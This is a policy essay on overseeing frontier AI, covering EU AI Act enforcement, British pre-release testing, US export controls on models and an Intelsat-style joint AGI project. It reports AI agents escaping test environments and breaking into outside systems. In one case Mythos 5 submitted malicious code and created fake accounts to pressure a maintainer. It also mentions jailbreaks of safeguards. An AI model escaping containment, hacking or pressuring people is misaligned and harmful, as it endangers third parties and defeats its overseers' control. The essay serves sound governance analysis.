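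An investigation could leave the Commission holding some of a company's most valuable secrets. *Article 78*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, to ask only for data they strictly need, and to delete it afterwards. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have signed an agreement that protects it. Under such an agreement, it could compare results with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests many of the same models. A developer might reasonably worry that giving more offices access to its weights makes them easier to steal, and confidentiality rules do little to prevent theft.

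### What the Commission did between May and December 2026

The duties on model providers began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. For that year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories of the code as acting in good faith even if they did not immediately carry out every commitment.

In May 2026 the Commission was negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI over access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, pointed out that from August companies would have to give access where necessary.

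In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by models being tested, and Google disclosed a similar incident in September. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in The Indian Express, quotes a Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of the July cases before making them public. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained to Tech Policy Press that Europe had responded to the first of these break-ins with "silence".

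The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and Mondaq reports that it sent its first requests for information under them on 29 August. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor talked to the AI Office informally. These were routine questions about compliance, but a company that ignored them risked a fine.

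The inquiries into the break-ins became formal in the autumn. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent requests for information, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), which cites a Euronews report of 14 October. The same day, Virkkunen told an audience in Dublin that enforcement had started, without naming any company.

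Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. Its unnamed sources expected a decision that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would allow for a fine, but under the July regulation the Commission could already have demanded access to the models or requested new safeguards without opening proceedings.

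### The incident that OpenAI did not report

OpenAI told the Commission about its July incident in advance, but it had been less forthcoming about one in May 2026, when its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code for the programming language Ruby. Soares, citing the news outlet Euractiv, writes that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to submit a report the AI Act required.

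This is a small example of concealment, whether or not OpenAI intended it. The AI Office has no equivalent of the radiation check in Richland that exposed ANF Lingen's mistake, and it learns of most incidents from the company responsible. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may help, but only if an employee notices the incident and is willing to report it.

A fine for the missing report would also be awkward to justify. In May, OpenAI already had a duty to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet punish anyone for breaching it and had promised leniency to signatories of the code. The acknowledgement may matter more as a legal position, because if OpenAI had to report an escape from a test, the Commission must believe that the Act covers at least some of what happens during testing.

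### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Many lawyers doubt that the Act covers a model before its release. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that Article 2(8) also puts such models outside the Act's scope. On this reading, an unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose model, so it cannot be classed as one with systemic risk, and the duties attached to that class do not apply.

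Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, also quotes his view that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test as putting an AI agent into service. In Soares's article, Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

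The Commission replied to Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers a model's "entire lifecycle", which begins with the main pre-training run and ends when the company retires the model. The Act partly supports this view. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The recitals, which explain a law's purpose but don't create duties on their own, call for evaluations before a model's first release and refer to serious incidents that its development causes. The duty to notify the Commission also begins when a company learns that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen well before the model is ready to sell.

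An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower version, saying "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but adding that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. One of the victims, the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, has customers in the EU.

The AI Office can ask how a developer contains its models before anything goes wrong if the duties cover the whole life cycle, but it has to wait for harm in the EU if the duties depend on it.

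Suppose that a model Tarn is testing escapes in March and breaks into the network of a hospital in Lyon. If Tarn releases the model in Europe in May, the Commission has a good case. Tarn had to assess the model's risks, including those from its development, and the break-in suggests that it did so badly. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But if Tarn scraps the model in April, it has never placed that model on any market, and the critics' reading of the definition is hard to rebut, even though the damage to the hospital is the same.

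The critics seem to be right about models that never reach the market, and the Commission seems to be right about those that do. This gives developers a bad incentive, because they could reduce their legal exposure by keeping a badly behaved model for internal use in California. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out to Soares that even a company whose model is on the market can tell regulators it has shut that model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators specify which precautions they could demand, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

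Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind the Court. Its final judgment on ANF Lingen came two years after the administrators left. A similar delay would span several generations of AI models, so developers may have to decide how to test new models without knowing whether the Act applies.

### Forty people and a panel of experts

The AI Office has a small staff for its work. Agence Europe reported before August that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, while The Next Web put the unit enforcing the rules for frontier models at 36 people. The Commission announced 38 more at the end of July, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. These counts probably cover different teams, but by any of them, a few dozen people are supervising most of the world's leading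 developers and answering complaints from the companies that build on their models.

The Commission has tried to make up for this with outside help. In June it appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can send the AI Office formal alerts about dangerous models and ask the Commission to request information from a company. The Commission can also appoint panel members as evaluators without a separate selection procedure.

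Most of the panel's members are academics, who serve in a personal capacity for two years at a time. The European Commission notes that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. According to Euronews, the experts warned that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. Such warnings are useful, but running a demanding evaluation against a company's own engineers takes full-time staff who know how frontier models work. Many people with that knowledge have worked for the developers, so the independence rules may exclude some of the best candidates.

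A Commission spokesperson, asked in September whether Europe needed new safeguards, said the EU already had "everything in place". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the EU has the legal powers, but he told Soares that the AI Office still lacks the political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them immediately. The record up to December fits his account better, since the Commission had asked questions within a month of getting its powers but had not announced an evaluation of any model.

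### The threat of American retaliation

The US government also objects to European technology fines. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies including SAP, Spotify and DHL as possible targets for fees or restrictions if the EU did not change course. The Commission replied that its rules apply equally to all companies operating in the EU.

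Neither case was about AI safety, but the AI Act is now part of the same dispute. The Associated Press reported in July 2026 that further large fines on American technology companies had irked Trump. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to raise tensions again, because Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

The United States has no vote in the AI Office, so it cannot block a decision from inside, as France and West Germany could in the Coal and Steel Community. It could still block one by threatening tariffs. A tariff would hurt European carmakers and wine growers who have nothing to do with AI, and their governments would complain to the Commission. The threat may never appear in an official decision. The Commission might only choose a smaller fine or a longer dialogue in response, which an outsider could not easily distinguish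 from ordinary caution.

The Commission can answer the charge of discrimination by pointing out that its summer requests went to more than 30 companies and that the AI Office's remit includes Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, notes that the US Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, the day of Virkkunen's speech in Dublin.

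A recall would be harder to carry through than a fine. European businesses depend heavily on American software, and taking a leading model off the market would hurt them as well as its developer. The developer might also guess that the EU would give way first, unless other large markets acted with it.

If the Commission opens proceedings, binding commitments may suit both sides better than a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic could promise stricter containment and outside checks on their test environments, and Washington would have no penalty to retaliate against. The July regulation allows the Commission to reopen a case if a company breaks such a promise. But the AI Office would need to see inside the test environments to detect a breach, and its legal right to do so is disputed.

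## British testing of American models and Washington's control over it

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Office may examine models that are still in testing. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to see such models, but it examines them regularly because American developers provide them voluntarily, sometimes months before the EU's testers get them. In 2026 the US government showed how easily it could interrupt this arrangement. In June it cut off all foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and in September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them.

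### What the British testers see

Britain founded the institute in 2023 as part of its science and technology ministry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all let it test models before release. Microsoft has agreed to testing by both the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. CAISI has agreements with five developers and has run more than 40 evaluations, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports. The United States therefore doesn't need British results to know what its own companies have built.

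The AI Security Institute sees more than a customer would. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes joint work with CAISI for which Anthropic and OpenAI supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A tester who knows which requests a filter is meant to catch can write one that gets past it, while a customer would have to find the gap by trial and error.

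The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out the institute's early plan to test models in three stages. Automated tests would come first, taking one to two weeks including checks and a report. In some of these tests the model answers a set of questions and another AI model grades it, while in others the model must break into a target computer and find a hidden "flag". If the results were worrying, staff would spend another week or two attacking the model by hand. After a large jump in ability, outside experts would probe the model for several weeks, and the institute might also measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it.

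A developer that hands over a model ten days before launch will get little more than the first stage of testing. Even the full procedure can't certify that a model is safe, and the institute thought the science was not mature enough for that. Its staff could not be sure their tests would reveal everything a model could do, and they thought someone might one day manipulate a model to fail the tests.

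Outsiders learn only part of what the institute finds. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute publishes results where it can, but he declined to say which companies' models it had received, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A company could therefore stop cooperating without the public noticing.

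The institute does publish some findings. Its first public overview, introduced in the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), drew on two years of tests. Individual results can also come out quickly. In April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the UK government warned business leaders in an open letter that the institute's own tests had found Mythos substantially better at hacking than any earlier model. The government added that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

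### A tester without a veto

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. A week later a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had tested both before launch.

In the same debate, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards, including some that could reveal how to make dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had launched them anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister did not address the alleged findings and replied that existing regulators were best placed to handle risks in their own sectors.

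Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the institute among those who tried to break Fable's safeguards before launch, and says that no tester found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Both accounts could be true if the institute found narrow gaps and Anthropic, which made the release decision, judged them tolerable.

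British ministers have so far preferred to keep testing voluntary. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and the government replied that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In August 2026 Narayan again defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

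By then the institute's own testing had also gone wrong. In 122 test runs in late July, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents built on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and disabled the hacking safeguards. It found no resulting harm, but a developer or the US government could cite the incident as a reason to share less.

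A legal veto might also reduce the institute's access to models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the think tank RUSI, observes that laboratories are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. The British testers may get deep access partly because they can't punish anyone for what they find. If Britain made testing a condition of sale, companies might provide only what the law required, and their lawyers would dispute what it required.

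### The June export controls

The US government had far more power over the release than the British testers did. The voluntary scheme that President Trump ordered on 2 June lets developers give the US government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers, so allied governments cannot know in advance which ones American officials will see first.

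On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to suspend access to both new models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

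As worded, the order covered the British institute's foreign staff like any other foreigners. It also took away the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered the EU only days before (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

The immediate cause of the withdrawal was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, Fable added little danger in this respect, and the government withdrew a product available to hundreds of millions of people because of a minor fault.

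If the peer's account is correct, the British institute found ways around the safeguards before launch and Anthropic released the model anyway. By contrast, Amazon's researchers found one way around them, the US government heard about it, and within three days of launch nobody could use the model. An ally that finds a serious flaw may therefore do best to report it to Washington, but officials there will decide whether it is serious enough to act on.

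On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos.

Lutnick wrote in his second letter, which Reuters saw, that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

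Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It would give designated American agencies early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its engineers available to help. It would also set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide significant computing power for government tests. To fix the reported flaw, it trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

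These terms give American evaluators much of what a shared inspectorate would want, but they give allied governments no role. The controls also had a limited purpose. Chatham House points out that blocking a model just before or after release does not slow development of the next one. A group of states worried about a dangerous training run would need a different power.

Anthropic complied with the June order but objected to how the government had acted. It said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and that the order did not meet that standard.

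### OpenAI's list of approved customers

OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the US government asked it to, without an order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the partners, about 20 companies. The difference matters to foreign customers because a government that approves a list can also remove names from it.

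OpenAI called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from "global partners". CNA reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

### The September request and the October reversal

In September the US government's controls began to affect the British testers directly. Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request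 came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A British official confirmed the report the next day.

A senior American official gave Politico the reason: "Because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, and that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. It is unclear how strictly the government had applied the policy before, since both British and American testers had examined Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch.

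This is escape through jurisdiction. A request from Washington was enough because Anthropic had no legal duty to the British that complying would have breached. Anthropic also had good reason to cooperate, since less than three months earlier the US government had reserved the right to reimpose export controls on the company's models.

The timing embarrassed Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham. Two days before the report, he had met Trump in New York during a visit to the United Nations. He used the visit to promote the institute as a leader in AI safety. Business Standard reports that he told business leaders he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

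The EU, meanwhile, was getting more access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 in September and had received GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, within about a week of its release on 3 September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had waited five months for Mythos after Anthropic first announced it. British testers had received Mythos much earlier, and ENISA was examining models already in use. But the AI Act gives the Commission a legal claim to evaluate models sold in Europe, while Britain has no similar claim if a company stops cooperating.

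The White House dropped its request in October. The Telegraph broke the news on 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, and Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain would keep its early access. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had brought ministers and technology executives together and made the breakthrough possible.

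When Bloomberg pressed Narayan on how long the agreement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In the same remarks, published by NDTV Profit, he said he was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models. He based that confidence on conversations he had held, which do not commit the next administration.

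### Oversight by permission

Washington could greatly weaken British testing without banning it. Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer, finishes a model 40 days before its planned launch. American officials take the full 30 days to review it, and Tarn may not send it to London until they finish. The institute then has ten days, which is enough for automated tests but not for weeks of work by experts. If the American review overruns by ten days, the British testers get the model on the same day as the public.

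An ally could reduce this risk by giving the home state a reason to keep it involved. Narayan described such a strategy to Parliament's Business and Trade Committee in July (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He wanted Britain to secure enough foreign chips first, then buy from more suppliers, and finally build, in a few areas, products that other countries would need. He had negotiated for 100,000 advanced chips to come to Britain, but ruled out spending heavily on a British rival to the leading language models.

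The first part of this plan does little for the institute. Chips made by American companies give Britain computing power but make it more dependent on the United States. British chip designs could give Britain some bargaining power, though Narayan was looking three to five years ahead.

The institute's expertise is a more immediate asset, because its staff find weaknesses in American developers' safeguards before criminals do. The companies probably wouldn't refuse a direct request from the White House to keep those tests, as Anthropic's behaviour in September suggests, and CAISI can do much of the same work. But the prospect of losing the tests might lead them to argue for Britain in private.

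Other critics want Britain to depend less on American models. In the June debate, a peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, said the institute could lead a team to train a British model for millions of pounds rather than billions. A domestic model could keep some public services running during another cut-off, but it would not give Britain any say over the American models that worry its testers.

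### Three plans from the heads of AI companies

The heads of three leading developers have proposed wider arrangements, and each would put power in different hands.

Altman has proposed a US-led forum that would offer access to advanced AI in exchange for compliance with common rules. This would turn the existing dependence into a bargain. Washington would hold most of the power, since it would lead the forum and can already cut off access. The companies would also have some influence because they own the models.

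Such a forum would make Britain safer than it is now only if the rules also limited when the United States could withdraw access. A notice period and a requirement to give reasons would have spared Britain the uncertainty of September. Ikenberry describes this trade, in which a leading state accepts limits on its own power so that weaker states will commit. The forum would be much less attractive if only the weaker members had obligations.

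Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the AI industry would pay for. Industry money could help the body hire people who understand frontier models, whose salaries public agencies struggle to match. The High Authority's levy also came from the companies it governed, but a steelmaker that disliked a decision could not withhold payment. If AI companies could set the budget or choose the directors, they would dominate the body. Even an independent body could not enforce its standards unless governments required companies to meet them.

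In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coalition of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep rivals from getting advanced chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped its opponents would eventually decide that accepting the same terms was better than continuing to compete.

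In this plan, the coalition's governments hold the power, especially those that control chips and frontier laboratories. Amodei is mainly concerned with the balance between democracies and their rivals, which is a separate matter from oversight of the developers. A coalition could succeed in denying chips to China while exercising little control over Anthropic. Its members might even oppose strict inspections if they thought these would slow their own companies.

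### A pledge that companies signed alongside states

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an initiative of French President Emmanuel Macron, bypasses the developers' home state. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026 together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

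Companies normally take on international obligations through their own government. But OpenAI and Anthropic made promises alongside foreign states although Washington had made none. France or Canada can therefore hold them to those promises without waiting for an American law. Shared alerts could help a country that would otherwise learn of a break-in from the victim.

The promises are weak, however, because the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide that a particular model needs no outside test. The Call also does nothing to stop the American government from interfering. If the White House asked Anthropic to keep its next model from French testers, the company would have to choose between keeping a voluntary pledge and obeying a government that can block its exports.

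An older group, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, connects the governments' testers. Its ten members include the United States, the EU, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as its coordinator in December 2025, as a minister told Parliament the following month (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The network aims to improve the science of testing. Kenyan officials can learn from it how to evaluate a model, but membership gives them no right to receive one.

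### Speed and secrecy against American dominance

The best argument for alliances is that they can start work before anyone has agreed on a law. Britain's institute was testing unreleased models within about a year of its founding, while the EU could not enforce its rules on model providers until August 2026. An institute can also change its methods when a new risk appears, without waiting for an amended regulation as the Commission may have to.

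Companies are also more willing to reveal how their safeguards work to a few testers they know than to a large international body. A serious test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon may require information about such weapons that no state would share with all its rivals. Britain and the United States have long exchanged intelligence, so their testers can compare results that a wider group could not see.

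A small alliance built around the developer's home state gives that state control over the other members' access. The British arrangement lacks Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's remedies, such as fixed voting rights and assets that a member would lose by leaving. Joint ownership of a developer or its computers could supply some of them, because the allies would then have property to defend.

China's absence is harder to fix from inside an alliance. The British testers can download Chinese models whose weights are public and examine them without anyone's permission. But they can't see those models before release, and by the time they find a dangerous ability, thousands of people may have copies. A Chinese developer also has no relationship with London that would encourage it to fix what the testers found.

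American restrictions may widen this gap. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. Countries that fear another sudden cut-off have more reason to choose such models, which no government can switch off remotely. Each country that does moves some of its AI use beyond the reach of Anglo-American testing.

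An alliance can make American models safer even if China stays outside it. Limiting how powerful those models become would be much harder, because American developers could object that their Chinese competitors face no such limit. The UN proposals are meant to bring both countries under common rules, but would lose much of the speed and secrecy that make the British arrangement work.

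## Intelsat and the proposal for a jointly owned AI project

Intelsat gave America's allies a share of the property and a vote on how to use it, both of which the British testers lack. The United States and a small group of allies founded the organisation in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites, and an American company managed it for about fifteen years. The research organisation Forethought has proposed a similar body to build the most advanced AI. Under this proposal, a frontier developer would work for a project that several states owned.

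### Why the United States shared its satellites

In 1961 the United States was behind the Soviet Union in human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US government wanted a quick success in the space race and a network that reached developing countries. AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, was planning its own satellites, mainly for the profitable routes between rich countries. In 1962 Congress instead created Comsat, a private company mandated to build a global system with other nations. Telecommunications carriers held half its shares and the public held the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

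Comsat could have gone ahead alone, having raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any other country had signed up. But the system needed ground stations abroad and internationally agreed radio frequencies, and a network imposed by Washington would have had little propaganda value. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

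The result was two agreements, signed in August 1964. One was between governments. The other covered the investments and was open to governments or telecommunications entities they chose, so Comsat could take part for the United States. Members contributed capital and paid for their use of the satellites. In return, they received a share of the profits and free access to the technical data.

Votes depended on expected use, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, partly because the count included long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii. It was guaranteed at least 50.5% however many countries joined, so nothing could pass against its wishes.

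Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so if Europe united against such a decision, the United States could wait two months and then pass it with the votes of those three countries. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

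### How the 1971 agreements loosened Comsat's hold

The Europeans had accepted these terms on condition that everyone would renegotiate them later. The United States agreed because it cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of a satellite type that could serve poor countries cheaply. Both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink.

The new agreements took effect in February 1973. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) required each member's investment share to match its share of use, so Comsat's share would fall as other countries' traffic grew. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board of governors, and the other governors divided any excess equally. For example, if Comsat accounted for half the relevant use on a board of twenty, it would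 lose ten percentage points of the vote and each of the other nineteen governors would gain about half a point.

The new voting rule also ended the absolute American veto. A substantive decision could pass with either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their voting shares. Comsat's 40% was enough to block the first route, but on a board of twenty, seventeen small members could use the second to overrule Comsat and two allies. Comsat therefore needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a decision.

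Comsat kept its management contract for only six more years. During the transition, a secretary general reported to the board on Comsat's work and could observe major contract negotiations, but could not take part in them or supervise the company. Intelsat's own director general then took over management, with instructions to contract out as much technical work as feasible. A joint AI project that relied on one developer would need a similar plan to replace that developer, which could otherwise come to dominate the project's owners.

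The United States did give up its privileged position as agreed. This is some evidence against the view that strong states never keep such promises, but the American lead was shrinking, as everyone had expected, whereas Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's problem concerns a state that is growing stronger. Forethought acknowledges that if American dominance in AI is likely to grow, Washington may be less willing to trade later influence for early control.

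### The duty to consult and the American rivals

The 1964 agreements ruled out separate regional systems. The 1971 treaty permitted them, but a member had to consult Intelsat before it or its companies used other satellites for international public services. An assembly with one vote per country then had six months to decide whether the other system would be technically compatible and whether it would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". Its findings were only recommendations. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt.

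In the 1980s President Reagan approved a policy of letting private companies compete with Intelsat. On 25 July 1985 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, conditionally authorised separate international systems. To limit the harm to Intelsat's main business, the new systems could carry private networks but not connect to the public telephone network. American officials admitted that no such restriction could be completely effective.

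By then Intelsat had more than a hundred members. Rein and Frank trace the American commitment to a global system from President Kennedy's offer in 1961 through the 1962 law and both sets of agreements in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*. Critics of the new policy could also cite the treaty's preamble, which stated the aim of a "single global commercial telecommunications satellite system", and the members' duty to act consistently with that aim.

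The other members could do little with that argument. The assembly could expel a country for breaking its obligations, but expelling the United States would have deprived Intelsat of its largest user. Any member could also leave with three months' notice. The treaty bound the United States in decisions about the shared satellites, where it needed other members' votes, but left it largely free to support Intelsat's competitors.

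Regional systems and then fibre-optic cables took more of Intelsat's business. It had to cut prices in rich countries to compete, and its rule against price discrimination forced it to make the same cuts in poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Rich members lost interest, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the original American motive for supporting it. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

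The member states kept a small organisation, ITSO, to protect their interests, including the orbital positions they regard as common heritage. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) records the loss of several positions in the past few years. In the latest case, the national authority responsible for a position's registration asked to cancel it four days before a treaty amendment to protect such positions took effect. If states sold a joint AI project, they would need to settle their remaining rights over its models before the sale.

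### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are important to the supply of AI chips. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, so that China might be more willing to join later.

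The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy shares too, but only countries would vote.

Members would promise not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project unless the project approved. They would also accept checks that an approved outside model was not learning to automate AI research. Countries outside the project would have to respect the limit to stay in good standing. Those in good standing would receive profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that refused to respect the limit.

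Forethought supports this near-monopoly mainly because it would let the project pause for a few months at a dangerous moment without a competitor overtaking it. The American law and treaty that created Intelsat never gave it comparable protection. A ban would address the weakness the United States exposed in 1985, provided members enforced it against American companies.

### What 52% of the vote can do

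Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself, with 52% of the vote.

Some of these "ordinary" decisions could be very important. The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes choosing the developer, deploying a model, releasing its weights and enforcing the treaty, but not approving an outside training run or changing the compute threshold. Under this draft, the United States could therefore allow an American company to exceed the threshold even if the other members objected.

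Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52%, so it could block any of them, but it would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass one. The other eight founders would together hold 15%, which is just enough. If one founder with an average share of 1.9% refused, the total would fall to 65.1%, and the United States would need support from countries outside the founding group. Because enforcement is a major decision, the United States could also veto any action against itself.

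These sums are correct only if all the equity carries votes, but shares owned by companies would carry none. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would vote, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of the votes. The United States could then make even major decisions alone. The same problem could arise at the start, before anyone had bought the 23%. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the American vote at 52% of the total, as Forethought seems to intend in its summary.

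Forethought's main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. Any four founders could block it, for example the four that joined because of their role in the chip supply. This founders' requirement is a better check on the United States than the two-thirds vote, but the draft treaty leaves it out.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, from 1973 | Forethought's proposal |
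|---|---|---|---|
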